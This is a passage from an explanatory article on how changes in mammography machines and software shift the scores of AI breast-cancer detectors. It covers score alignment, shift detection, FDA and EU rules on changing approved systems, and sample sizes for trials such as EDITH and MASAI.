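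The team also trained the classifier to find suspicious examinations. When trained on the Newfoundland data alone, it had an AUC of 0.737 on new examinations from the same programme. The team then added abnormal cases from the other datasets to the training set and tested the classifier on the same Newfoundland images.

| Abnormal cases added in training | AUC | Sensitivity at a fixed threshold |
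|---|---|---|
| None | 0.737 | 66% |
| CMMD | 0.644 | 55% |
| CBIS-DDSM | 0.640 | 55% |
| Both | 0.620 | 53% |

Adding more cases made the classifier worse. All the normal examinations came from Newfoundland, so any sign that an image came from elsewhere was also a sign that it was abnormal. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues argue that the classifier learned to recognise the source instead of the disease, which is useless when all the test images come from Newfoundland.

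That explanation is plausible, but another of their results counts against it. They tested the classifiers on mixed sets in which all the normal cases and some of the abnormal ones came from Newfoundland, and the remaining abnormal cases came from the outside datasets. A classifier that relied on the source should have done very well on these sets, like the useless AI system in the example above, but the AUCs were only 0.648 to 0.653. The added cases may have done harm for a different reason, for instance because tumours that had already led to a biopsy look different from the subtle findings in screening.

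The size of the loss is also uncertain, because the Newfoundland test set had only about 30 suspicious examinations and the main analysis treated the four images from each examination as independent. The experiment is good evidence that an image's source remains recognisable after standard preparation, but weaker evidence about how much a classifier uses that information to detect cancer.

### Opposite results on Philips images

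In Sweden, the AI systems did better on Philips images than on GE images, but Blum and colleagues found the reverse in St. Gallen. The two studies used different follow-up times and different methods for choosing thresholds, so their published sensitivities are not directly comparable. A better comparison is to apply a single threshold within each study and compare the results between manufacturers.

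| AI system | Healthy women flagged, GE | Healthy women flagged, Philips | Cancers flagged, GE | Cancers flagged, Philips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-1, Sweden | 5.9% | 9.2% | 47% | 67% |
| AI-2, Sweden | 9.4% | 7.4% | 51% | 60% |
| AI-3, Sweden | 7.7% | 8.8% | 47% | 67% |
| ProFound, St. Gallen | 22.4% | 4.6% | 90% | 66% |

The Swiss figures for cancers are based on only 21 examinations on GE machines and 35 on Philips. The figures for healthy women are based on thousands of examinations in both countries, and the difference between manufacturers clearly runs in opposite directions for ProFound and two of the Swedish systems. The length of follow-up cannot explain this, since it was the same for both manufacturers within each study and has little effect on which women count as healthy.

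The difference in machines is more serious. The Swiss team compared the Philips MicroDose L50 with the GE Pristina in 2022 and 2023. The Swedish images were up to 14 years older, and most of the GE ones came from the Senographe Essential, the Pristina's predecessor. If AI systems perform poorly on images from the Essential, Philips would compare more favourably with GE in Sweden than in Switzerland.

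*AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* offers some support for this from two Norwegian sites with GE machines. The AI system gave its highest score to 94.8% of screen-detected cancers in Stavanger, which had used the Pristina from 2018, but to 85.6% in Bergen, which used only the Essential. However, the Swedish results by year point the other way, because AI systems were worse at separating the later cancers from healthy examinations even though many of the images came from the Pristina. A weak GE model would not explain why ProFound's scores were also far lower on Philips images than on Siemens images.

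All the Swedish Philips images came from one region, so that region's staff, image settings and mix of cancers may also have contributed to the results there.

The best evidence that the AI system matters comes from within the Swedish study. All three systems scored the same examinations, so the women, machines and settings were identical. Yet AI-1 flagged more healthy women on Philips images than on GE images, while AI-2 flagged fewer, and both differences are much too large to be chance. The Philips machines alone cannot explain why false positives rose for one system and fell for another. However, all three systems gave cancers higher scores on Philips images, which suggests that the images or the cancers themselves also played a part.

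Knowing which AI product was used is not enough to predict whether its performance will differ between machines. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, tested version 2.8 of Vara on about a million examinations in Norway. Its AUC was practically the same on images from the Philips L50 (0.900) and the GE SenoClaire (0.895). In Sweden, version 2.1 of Vara and the two other systems tested all did significantly better on Philips images. The developer may have improved Vara's performance on GE images between versions, but the two studies also used different GE models, and the Norwegian Philips images all came from one centre.

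The shift therefore probably depends on the combination of a particular version of an AI system with a particular machine and its settings, not on Philips machines in general. A programme with Philips machines should not assume that its scores will be too low because they were in St. Gallen, or that its AI system will rank cancers especially well because three others did in Östergötland. Running ProFound on the Swedish images would test this directly by showing whether its scores are also low on Philips images that the other AI systems handled well. Cossío and colleagues designed VAI-B so that developers could add new AI systems to it.

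## Detecting and correcting shifted scores without diagnoses

A centre cannot predict from the Swedish and Swiss results which way an AI system's scores will move on a new machine, so it has to find out from its own examinations. Diagnoses would give the clearest answer, but they come too slowly. Each machine in Aberdeen took about 310 mammograms a month, which at a detection rate of 8 per 1,000 means two or three cancers. A month after a software upgrade, the centre would have only those cancers from which to judge the AI system's sensitivity on that machine. Setting a new threshold by hand required about a hundred confirmed cancers per software version.

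Scores, unlike diagnoses, are available as soon as the AI system has processed the images. An Aberdeen machine took about 70 mammograms a week. If the AI system normally flags 11% of them, a threefold rise would increase the weekly flags from about eight to about 23, so staff could notice the problem within a week. It is harder to tell from the scores alone what caused the change or whether a correction would be safe.

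### Aligning the scores of two machines

Roschewitz and colleagues proposed a correction that uses only scores, which they call Unsupervised Prediction Alignment. "Unsupervised" means that nobody needs to know which women had cancer. The method is histogram matching again, but it adjusts the AI system's scores instead of the grey levels of the images:

1. Collect scores from a reference machine, for which the threshold is known to work, and from the new machine. For each machine, work out F(s), the share of examinations that score s or lower.
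2. Pair up the scores at which the two shares are equal, and join the pairs with straight lines.
3. Use these lines to convert every later score from the new machine.

In symbols, a score s from the new machine becomes

aligned score = F_ref⁻¹(F_new(s))

which is the score that has the same rank on the reference machine. The threshold does not change.

The invented figures below show how this works with seven pairs.

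| Share of examinations at or below the score | Score on reference machine | Score on new machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 95% | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 99% | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With a threshold of 0.20, the AI system flags 10% of examinations on the reference machine. On the new machine, 0.20 lies a little over halfway between 0.10 and 0.28, so about 67% of examinations score lower and the system flags the other 33%.

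Suppose a woman's examination on the new machine scores 0.34. That is halfway between 0.28 and 0.40, so the aligned score is halfway between 0.12 and 0.20:

0.12 + (0.34 − 0.28) / (0.40 − 0.28) × (0.20 − 0.12) = 0.16

This is below the threshold, so the AI system no longer flags her. A score of 0.46 becomes 0.26, which it still flags. Exactly 10% of the examinations on the new machine score 0.40 or more, and only these end up at 0.20 or above.

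Raising the new machine's threshold from 0.20 to 0.40 would flag the same women as converting its scores. But conversion also lets radiologists read the scores in the same way on every machine, which separate thresholds in St. Gallen would not have allowed. Roschewitz and colleagues checked this with the expected calibration error, the average gap between a network's predicted probability of cancer and the share of cases that turn out to be cancer. The error was 0.13 on the reference machine and 0.29 on an unfamiliar one, where alignment reduced it to 0.14. The aligned scores were therefore comparable between machines, but they were not accurate probabilities, because even 0.13 is a large gap when only about 2% of the images are positive.

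### Tests on four manufacturers' machines

The team trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, on 12,285 cases from OPTIMAM. They used 3,221 examinations from Hologic machines as the reference and set the threshold where sensitivity and specificity were equal. They then tested the network on examinations from IMS Giotto machines in Hungary and from Siemens and GE machines in the UK, none of which were used in training. Each test used 1,000 randomly chosen examinations to fit the alignment and 2,500 others to measure the result, and the team repeated it 500 times.

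| Machines | Youden index before alignment | Youden index after alignment |
|---|---|---|
| IMS Giotto, Hungary | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| Siemens, UK | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| GE, UK | 0.644 | 0.640 |

The Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) barely changed on the Siemens and GE images, although the team reports that the balance between sensitivity and specificity had shifted on all three machines and that alignment largely restored it. A gain in one can offset a loss in the other, so a nearly unchanged index does not show that the threshold had been right. The team told reviewers in the published *Peer Review File* that the network's AUC was about 0.89 on every machine. With the normal curves of the worked example, that AUC gives a sensitivity and specificity of 81% each at the balanced threshold, and an index of 0.61. If all the scores rise by 0.3 standard deviations, sensitivity becomes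 88% and specificity 71%, but the index only falls to 0.59.

On the same assumptions, an index of 0.295 means that the scores on the Giotto images had shifted by about 1.4 standard deviations, more than in Aberdeen. The machines may not account for all of this shift, because every Giotto image came from Hungary and all the others from the UK. When a reviewer raised this problem, the team replied that alignment had worked despite any unknown differences between the women. That is true, but the experiment still cannot show how much of the shift the machines caused. The balance also shifted on microscope slides of tissue from hospitals with different staining methods, and alignment largely restored it there too.

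As few as 250 examinations from the new machine, without diagnoses, were enough to restore the balance. The team also got stable results with 1,000 reference examinations and 500 new ones, and they point out that many screening sites would collect 500 within days. However, they fit a separate alignment for each machine, and at Aberdeen's pace a single machine would need about three and a half weeks to reach 250. A centre could speed this up by combining examinations from machines with the same model, software and settings.

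A stricter threshold requires more examinations. The network in these tests flagged roughly a fifth of the healthy images. If a centre wants to flag 5% of women instead, only 12 or 13 of its 250 examinations will lie above the threshold. By chance alone, the true flag rate after alignment could then be anywhere from about 2% to 8%. With 1,000 examinations, the range narrows to roughly 3.5% to 6.5%. Alignment is least certain for the highest scores, because 250 women in ordinary screening include only about two with cancer.

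The team also simulated changes over time. In one simulation a new machine gradually replaced the old one, in another the two ran side by side, and in a third the team imitated a software update by sharpening the images from the reference machine. The sharpening abruptly upset the balance between sensitivity and specificity, and alignment soon restored it. Because the women and the original exposures came from the same source before and after, the simulation is good evidence that sharpening alone can make a threshold fail. However, real upgrades may change several things at once, as Hologic's version 1.10.0.412 did.

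In these simulations, the software recalculated the alignment every week from the previous two weeks' scores. In the first week after an update, it had only scores from before the update and could not correct the shift. In the second week, half of the scores were still from before the update. A centre that knows the date of an upgrade could avoid some of this delay by discarding the earlier scores, but it would still need time to collect new ones.

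The team included people from Kheiron, the company that made Mia, but they tested a simple research model. Its AUC of 0.89 was well below Mia's 0.95 in Aberdeen. The paper has no results for Mia or for the Aberdeen images, so it does not show whether alignment would have fixed the problem there, although it was the kind of problem alignment is meant to correct. One reviewer thought the method was so simple that companies might already be using it, but the team knew of none that did. A centre with the standard version of Mia could not apply the method on its own, because it does not receive the scores.

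### When alignment makes things worse

Alignment never changes the order of two examinations from the same machine, so it cannot improve the AUC on that machine. A reviewer objected that a new machine with a different beam, detector and image processing would generally change the AUC, and that no matching of scores could then restore the original sensitivity and specificity. The team replied that the AUC commonly carries over in practice, as their network's had to machines from three other manufacturers. But when Hickman and colleagues tested their Hologic-trained density network on GE images, its AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.56.

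If the ranking gets worse, alignment can hide the problem. In the last row of the earlier worked example, cancers scored 1.0 lower on the new machine while healthy examinations scored as before, and sensitivity fell from 80% to 44%. Alignment would bring the flag rate back to 5.7% but raise sensitivity only to 45%. Staff who monitored the flag rate would see nothing wrong. On a machine like the Philips model in St. Gallen, where both the ranking and the threshold may have been affected, alignment could at best correct part of the loss.

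The method also depends on the new machine's examinations containing about the same share of cancers as the reference set. If p is that share, then

flag rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false-positive rate

Alignment forces the flag rate back to its reference value, whatever p is. Suppose the reference flag rate is 10% and 20% of the women examined at a new clinic have cancer. After alignment, the AI system flags only 10 of every 100 women, although 20 have cancer, so it misses at least half of the cancers even if every flag is correct. With the normal curves of the worked example, and 9 cancers per 1,000 women in the reference set, sensitivity would fall from 88% to 48%. This could happen even if the machine and the AI system were identical at both places, and alignment would then be the sole cause of the missed cancers beyond those expected at the original sensitivity.

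A clinic that examines recalled women could easily have this many cancers, since about one in four women referred for further checks in England has cancer. Two ordinary screening centres will differ much less. If the share of women with cancer doubled from 0.9% to 1.8%, the proper flag rate would rise by only about 0.7 percentage points, so ignoring the difference would do little harm. In the team's tests, the share of positive images was 2.5% in the reference set and 1.8% or 1.9% in the others.

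If a clinic knows its share of cancers, it can still use the method by sampling examinations from the reference set to match that share. This requires diagnoses for the reference set, which the developer already has from choosing the threshold.

A change in age or breast density is harder to deal with. If a centre starts screening women with denser breasts, scores may rise, and alignment will lower them as though the machine had caused the rise. This may remove some false alarms, but it may also lower scores that reflected a higher risk of cancer. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring who is being screened, and perhaps waiting a few days before applying a correction so that someone can look for other causes. If the cause of the shift is too uncertain, they advise against correcting it automatically.

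The team used the tissue slides to test what happens when only the share of cancers changes. The further this share moved from the reference, the more alignment changed the scores. A large correction is therefore a useful warning that something has changed, but it does not show what the change was.

### Distinguishing a new machine from more cancers

The formula for the flag rate implies that if only the share of women with cancer changes, the flag rate cannot rise by more percentage points than that share does. A jump from 11% to 33% would need at least 22 more women with cancer in every 100, which is impossible in ordinary screening. Staff can therefore rule out prevalence shift as the sole cause without further software. The cause is less obvious when the change is smaller or when cancer is common in the clinic.

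In later work on identifying shifts, Roschewitz and colleagues developed an automatic test for these cases. It needs a labelled reference set and a set of new, unlabelled images. It uses the AI system's output and a second network that turns each image into a list of numbers describing its general appearance. Because this second network was trained on everyday photographs without labels, it is sensitive to many kinds of visual change, including ones the AI system has learned to ignore as irrelevant to its task.

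First, the software checks whether anything has changed, in two ways. It compares the scores with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

D = the maximum of |F_ref(s) − F_new(s)|

In the table of invented scores, the gap is largest at 0.12, where 80% of the reference examinations but only 53% of the new ones have that score or lower, so D is 27 percentage points. With 1,000 reference examinations and 250 new ones, chance alone would produce a gap of more than about 10 points only once in 20 comparisons.

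The software also compares the images. For each pair of images it calculates a similarity κ, which is 1 if their lists of numbers are identical and close to 0 if they are very different. It then combines the averages:

MMD² = average κ within the reference set + average κ within the new set − 2 × average κ between the sets

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. If both sets contain the same mix of images, the three averages are about equal and the result is near zero. To estimate how large a result chance could produce, the software repeatedly shuffles the images between the two sets and recalculates. Because it runs several tests at once, it also applies a stricter significance threshold to each.

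If either test detects a change, the software tries to identify the cause:

1. It estimates the share of each diagnosis in the new set from the AI system's output.
2. It draws a new sample from the reference set with the same shares.
3. It compares the images again. If they no longer differ, the cause is a prevalence shift.
4. If they still differ, the images themselves have changed. The software then compares the scores again. If the scores differed before step 2 but no longer do, it concludes that both kinds of shift are present. Otherwise it concludes that only the images have changed.

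The estimate in step 1 uses a weight for each diagnosis, w_i, which is its share in the new set divided by its share in the reference set. If p_i is the probability that the AI system gives to diagnosis i for an image, the software looks for the weights that come closest to satisfying

reference share of i = average over the new images of p_i / (w_1p_1 + w_2p_2 + …)

Dividing by the weighted sum makes an image count for less if its type has become more common, so the right weights bring the average back to the reference share. This works only if the AI system's probabilities mean the same thing on both sets of images. A new machine can change what they mean, so the software compares the images again in step 3.

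### Accuracy on mammograms

The mammography test used EMBED, a large American collection with images from six machines. The AI system sorted breasts into four density categories rather than looking for cancer, so "prevalence" here means the share of women in each category. The team used 1,000 reference examinations and up to 250 new ones, and repeated each test 200 times. They simulated an acquisition shift by changing the mix of machines, for example by reducing the most common machine's share from 79% to 55% or 33%.

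In the longer version of their paper, Roschewitz and colleagues report that with 250 new examinations, a comparison of the scores alone detected 25% of these acquisition shifts. A comparison of the images detected at least 80%, provided the network describing them had some training. The full procedure identified acquisition shifts correctly more than 80% of the time, and 79% of the time when the mix of machines and the density categories changed together. In the final version of the paper, accuracy averaged over mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of the retina was 91% for prevalence shifts and 87% for changes in the images.

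These are good results for a method that uses no new diagnoses, but they may not carry over to cancer screening, because cancer is far rarer than any of the density categories. If the share of women with cancer doubled from 0.9% to 1.8%, the largest gap between the two score distributions would be about 0.7 percentage points, assuming the normal curves of the worked example. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would need more than 70,000 examinations in each set to detect that gap reliably. The software would therefore nearly always miss such a prevalence shift, although this would hardly matter for the threshold.

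False alarms are a more practical concern. On the mammograms, the procedure detected a shift in somewhat more than the intended 5% of cases where nothing had changed. Even a correct alarm may not require action, since a change in the images does not necessarily affect the AI system. The low detection rate of the score test suggests that many of the simulated shifts had little effect on the density scores. A centre that changed its thresholds after every alarm from the image test could disrupt a system that was working well.

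The opposite mistake is possible when an upgrade raises many scores at once. The software may then overestimate the share of cancers in step 1, choose too many cancers for the new reference sample in step 2, and report in step 4 that both the images and the prevalence have changed. The density results suggest that this error is fairly uncommon, but they don't show how often it would happen with a cancer detector.

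The method also cannot distinguish an acquisition shift from a population shift, because both change the images. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest adding recorded patient information, such as age. Screening centres can also check their DICOM headers and compare machines, which is how the Aberdeen team traced the jumps to a software upgrade.

### Rules on changing an approved AI system

An AI system that aligns its own scores changes which women it flags, so regulators have an interest in how it does this. Roschewitz and colleagues see alignment as a way to correct scores between regular audits, not as a replacement for them, and expect companies would have to agree the procedure with regulators first.

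In the United States, a 2022 law allows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise changes to a product in advance. The company submits a predetermined change control plan along with the product. Once the FDA has authorised both, the company can make the planned changes without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) lists three parts of a plan: a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The current edition, from 2025, lists the same parts. The recommendations are not legally binding.

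A plan can cover new makes, models or versions of an imaging machine. It should explain whether software or people will make each change, and whether the change will be the same everywhere or differ between sites. So the rules do not exclude an AI system that recalibrates itself at a single screening centre. But the FDA does not promise to accept automatic changes. It weighs each product's benefits and risks, and suggests that companies set limits on what the software may change. For alignment, such a limit could be the largest correction the software may make without a person's approval.

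Testing is likely to be the main obstacle. The plan has to state in advance what results a change must achieve. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a company wants its AI system for checking feeding tubes on chest X-rays to work with additional X-ray machines. It may add them under its plan after showing that the system's performance on them is statistically equivalent to its performance on the original machines. A similar comparison for breast cancer would need diagnoses for women screened on the new machine. Alignment can restore the flag rate within weeks, but the company would still need those diagnoses to show that sensitivity had recovered too. A company might propose small automatic corrections while it collects that evidence, and the FDA would have to decide whether this was safe enough.

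A significant change that falls outside the authorised plan, or does not follow its protocol, will probably need a new application. Departing from the plan can also make the product illegal to sell. A hospital unhappy with an AI system's flag rate therefore cannot assume that the company is free to adjust it. Switching to another threshold would presumably be easier if the FDA has already cleared several for the product.

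Companies also extend their products to new machines through ordinary regulatory applications. AuntMinnie's *FDA clears DeepHealth SmartMammo AI algorithm* reports that the FDA first cleared DeepHealth's SmartMammo for Hologic machines in 2022 and later expanded the clearance to GE's Pristina. Ben Glocker, who is last author on both papers by Roschewitz and colleagues, works part-time for DeepHealth.

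The European Union regulates these products as medical devices and will also regulate them under its AI Act, which classes them as high-risk. As adopted in 2024, the Act has a provision similar to the American plans. If a high-risk AI system continues to learn after it goes on sale, changes that the company specified in its first conformity assessment are not substantial modifications and do not require a new assessment. It is unclear whether this covers software that only rescales its scores, since its network does not continue to learn.

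For now, the question is mostly theoretical. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force in July 2026, amended the AI Act and delayed many of its requirements. Those for high-risk AI in medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028, the date also given in MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter*. Until then, companies that want to change a threshold have to follow the existing medical device rules, which require them to agree substantial changes with their notified body, the organisation that certifies the product.

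Both sets of rules will then apply, although the amended Act allows the European Commission to limit individual AI requirements where the device rules protect patients equally well. This arrangement may change again before 2028. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, the Commission proposed in December 2025 to make the device rules the main framework for AI medical devices.

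## How large and varied a multi-site test must be

Score checks can show within weeks that something has changed, but a health service needs results from women whose diagnoses it knows to find out whether an AI system still detects cancer. The largest trial to collect such results is EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), which began recruiting in the UK in November 2026. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) gives its size as nearly 700,000 women over three years.

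### The design of EDITH

The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), plans for 660,000 women at about 30 screening centres. Every centre takes part in all three arms. The organisers randomise whole clinic days, so all the women at a clinic on a given day are in the same arm:

- On control days, two humans read each examination as usual.
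- On second-reader days, one human reads the examination and the AI system replaces the other.
- On triage days, the AI system scores the examination first. One human reads it if the score is low and two if it is high, and they can see the AI result. Examinations with very high scores always go to arbitration.

Each centre uses one AI system, which the organisers allocate at random. The BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reports that there are five systems, or about six centres for each. The registry entry does not name them.

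The two main outcomes are the cancer detection rate and the recall rate. The trial team regards detecting one extra cancer per 1,000 women as a meaningful gain and will accept up to two extra recalls per 1,000. It will also count arbitrations, examinations the AI system fails to read, and interval cancers within three years. The main analysis will come at the end of the four-year trial, before the data on interval cancers are complete.

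The entry gives no rule for choosing thresholds or for handling machine and software upgrades during the trial, although the full protocol may cover both. A smaller study, planned for near the end of the trial, will run the participating companies' AI systems on stored trial mammograms to learn which system works best with each manufacturer's machines. The team also wants to develop a way to monitor AI systems after a national rollout.

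The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) adds that each centre may start with a short set-up phase. During this phase, two human readers assess every examination as usual while the AI system also scores it, so that staff can check that the system works as expected. The readers may take the AI result into account, so the scores can influence care, unlike in a silent run.

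### How many cancers a test needs

To estimate a share p to within a margin d either way, with 95% confidence, a test needs about

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

cases. For sensitivity, only women with cancer count as cases. The table assumes a true sensitivity of 90% and 8 cancers per 1,000 women, as in Aberdeen.

| Margin of error | Cancers needed | Women needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 35 | about 4,400 |
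| 5 points | 139 | about 17,400 |
| 3 points | 385 | about 48,100 |
| 2 points | 865 | about 108,100 |

Comparing two machines requires a larger test. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop in sensitivity from 90% on one machine to 80% on the other, a test needs about 200 cancers from each machine, which means screening about 25,000 women on each.

The UK audit found 36 combinations of machine model and software version, so measuring an AI system's sensitivity to within 5 percentage points on each would take about 625,000 women. EDITH's 660,000 would be just enough if every combination contributed equally, if nobody upgraded a machine during the trial, and if the AI system scored every woman's images. None of these conditions is likely to hold. Counting processing settings separately would also raise the number of combinations well above 36.

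Rare software versions are the hardest to test, because some run on only one machine. At Aberdeen's pace of about 310 examinations a month, it would take almost five years to collect 139 cancer cases from a single machine. More money would not help, because the version could be out of use before enough of the women screened on it had developed cancer.

Researchers can avoid scoring the examinations of all 17,400 women by taking 139 cancers from an archive and adding a few hundred healthy examinations from the same machines. However, a centre must still have screened 17,400 women on the version in question.

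In EDITH's main trial, comparing AI systems also means comparing groups of about six centres, with different machines and different women. The smaller study avoids this problem by running every system on the same images, which can be reused for any number of systems.

But using cancers from the AI arms may bias the test towards the AI system that helped to find them. If only one system could detect a tumour, doctors would probably find it only at a centre using that system. Using cancers from the control arm would avoid this bias. At 8 per 1,000, that arm's 220,000 women would have about 1,760 cancers, enough to measure sensitivity to within 5 percentage points in only 12 equal groups. That might be enough to compare results by manufacturer, and perhaps by machine model, but not by software version.

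### Why a flag rate needs so few examinations

If an AI system normally flags 10% of women, the formula again gives 139 for a margin of 5 points, since p × (1 − p) is the same for 10% as for 90%. Estimating the flag rate therefore takes only 139 examinations, because every woman screened counts towards it. Estimating sensitivity takes 17,400, because only women with cancer count.

A sample of 300 examinations is enough to clearly show a jump in the flag rate from 10% to 30%, roughly what happened in Aberdeen. The expected number of flags rises from 30 to 90, while chance would rarely change the count by more than 10. Checking all 36 pairs this way would take about 10,800 examinations and would not require any diagnoses.

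Small changes take longer to confirm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 13%, a centre needs about 1,800 examinations before the change and 1,800 after it. One machine would take almost six months to produce the second 1,800. A drop in sensitivity may barely change the flag rate, as in the worked example of a ranking failure.

### More women or more sites?

Adding women at the same sites makes the results for those sites more precise, but it does not bring in machines that the sites lack. If a fraction s of all sites use a particular software version, the chance that k randomly chosen sites all lack it is

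(1 − s)^k

If 5% of sites use a version, the chance that a test includes none of them is 81% with four sites, 74% with six and 21% with thirty. It takes 59 sites to bring that chance below 5%. EDITH as a whole, with thirty sites, would therefore probably include such a version, but the six centres using any one of its AI systems live probably would not.

Testing at more sites also gives a better estimate of how much results vary between sites. Suppose that a test measures specificity precisely at five sites and finds a standard deviation of 2 points between them. If sites vary according to a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could be from 1.2 to 5.7 points. With thirty sites, the range narrows to between 1.6 and 2.7 points. A health service deciding whether to install an AI system at a new centre needs to know this spread as much as the average.

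Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, combined 14 studies with more than 1.2 million examinations and found an average AUC of 0.890 for AI systems working alone. The 95% confidence interval for that average was 0.858 to 0.915. The prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result would be expected to fall, was much wider, from 0.731 to 0.960.

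On the scale that they used for the calculation, the prediction interval is roughly

average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

where τ is the standard deviation of the true results between studies, SE is the standard error of the average, and t is about 2.2 for this number of studies. More data can shrink SE but not τ. Working backwards from the published intervals, even perfect knowledge of the average would narrow the range only to about 0.74–0.96. Machines account for an unknown part of the spread, since the studies also used different AI systems and screened different women. Ciurescu and colleagues conclude that a programme still has to validate an AI system locally before using it.

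### What EDITH's main outcomes can resolve

The next table gives approximate 95% margins of error for the difference between one AI arm and the control arm, assuming 8 cancers and 40 recalls per 1,000 women and equal numbers of women at each centre. Similarities between women screened on the same day would widen the margins somewhat.

| Results from | Women per arm | Margin, cancers per 1,000 | Margin, recalls per 1,000 |
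|---|---|---|---|
| The whole trial | 220,000 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| One AI system (six centres) | 44,000 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| One centre | 7,300 | 2.9 | 6.3 |

The whole trial is large enough for its main purpose, but a single centre's results are too imprecise to reveal even an extreme failure. If a software upgrade lowered the scores at one centre so far that its AI system never flagged anyone, the human reader might still find about 90% of the cancers on second-reader days, in line with the seven-site evaluation of Mia. The centre would then detect about 0.8 fewer cancers per 1,000 women, well within its margin of 2.9. Averaged over 30 centres, the loss would be about 0.03 per 1,000.

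A flag rate of zero, however, would be obvious within a day or two. EDITH could therefore detect many threshold failures at almost no extra cost by recording each machine's software version and weekly flag rate. The registry entry lists the AI threshold among the data for studying readers' behaviour, but does not mention recording either of these.

### MASAI tested one type of machine

EDITH's target of one extra cancer per 1,000 comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a randomised trial in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported screening and 52,872 to ordinary double reading, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The trial used four screening sites in south-west Sweden, one type of mammography machine and one AI system, which Hall (2026) identifies as Transpara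 1.7.0 in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*.

Examinations with a score of 10, the highest, went to two radiologists, and the rest to one. The radiologists also used the AI system to help them find suspicious areas. The latest results, which epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026) summarises, are encouraging:

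| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

RACGP, the Australian college of general practitioners, reports false-positive rates of 1.5% with AI support and 1.4% without, and 27% fewer interval cancers of aggressive types in the AI group.

The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower with AI support, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. This met the trial's non-inferiority margin but did not show a reduction. The trial included 106,000 women, but only about 175 had interval cancers. An earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women was also inconclusive about cancers found at screening. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports 6.1 of these cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without, a difference that just missed statistical significance (P = 0.052).

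EDITH's test would be even stricter if the team applied the wording of its registry entry literally. The entry describes a test of whether the true difference is at least one cancer per 1,000. Passing it would require a measured difference of about 1.5, so a repeat of MASAI's interim result would not be enough.

Using one machine type made MASAI easier to interpret, because one threshold could suit every site, but it also means the trial provides no evidence about other machines. This matters because the AI score determined how many radiologists read each examination. In the Norwegian data described earlier, MASAI's rule would have sent about 5% of Stavanger's screen-detected cancers to a single reader, compared with 14% of those in Bergen, where the GE machines were older. The single reader would still have found many of them, so the difference in missed cancers would be smaller.

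### Comparing test designs

| Design | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One pooled result | A failure on most of the machines | A severe failure on a few machines |
| Results by site | A failure that affects a whole site | A failure on one machine, or one that began halfway through the test |
| Results by machine model and software version | Threshold failures, even on fairly rare versions, and ranking failures on common ones | Ranking failures on rare versions, and any failure on versions not in the test |
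| Leaving one site out | Training or thresholds that work only at familiar sites | Failures on machines that none of the sites has |
| Silent run on local images | Threshold failures on the centre's current machines | Most ranking failures, and the effects of later upgrades |
| Fixed test set | Changes in ranking or threshold caused by a new version of the AI system | Any change in a centre's machines |
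| Randomised trial | The effect on cancers found, recalls and workload | A failure at one centre |

Breaking results down by version requires a choice about how to treat small groups. One option is a hierarchical model, which pulls each group's result towards the overall average. EDITH will use such models to allow for similarities within clinic days and centres. If a similar model covered software versions, the weight on a version's own result would be

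w = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

where τ is now the standard deviation of true sensitivity between versions and SE is the standard error for that version. Suppose that sensitivity averages 90%, τ is 3 points, and a version with 35 cancers has a measured sensitivity of 75%. Its standard error is about 5 points, so w is about 0.26 and the model's estimate is 86%. This is sensible if versions usually differ little and 75% was mostly bad luck. But if an upgrade has really damaged the ranking, the model will make the damage look much smaller. Evaluators should therefore publish the raw counts as well.

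Leaving one site out means training the AI system on all the other sites, testing it on the omitted site, and repeating this for each site. With a finished commercial product, evaluators can do the same with the threshold alone, choosing it from the other sites' examinations and checking the flag rate and sensitivity at the omitted site. This imitates installing the AI system somewhere new, but only if the omitted site differs from the others. When 25 of 30 sites have the same machine model and software, leaving out one of the 25 barely tests for acquisition shift. Leaving out all examinations from one model or software version would be a better test.

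A silent run uses the machines that will supply the images. Kelly and colleagues' run in London quickly showed that the thresholds were too low, but it included too few cancers to rule out a modest drop in how well the system ranked examinations. A centre can include more cancers by running the AI system on stored examinations. At 8 cancers per 1,000 cases, the 10,000 past cases per centre that Google used in the study by Warren and colleagues would estimate the flag rate to within about 0.6 percentage points and sensitivity to within about 6.6. But past cases can mislead if the centre has since replaced its machines, as the London run showed.

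### Retesting on the same images with PERFORMS

PERFORMS (Personal Performance in Mammographic Screening) is a British scheme that tests readers every year on sets of difficult cases with known diagnoses. Researchers used ten of its sets, 600 cases in all, to compare two consecutive versions of Lunit INSIGHT MMG, one of the AI systems in the Swedish threshold study. They also had results from more than 1,200 human readers who took the same tests between 2012 and 2023.

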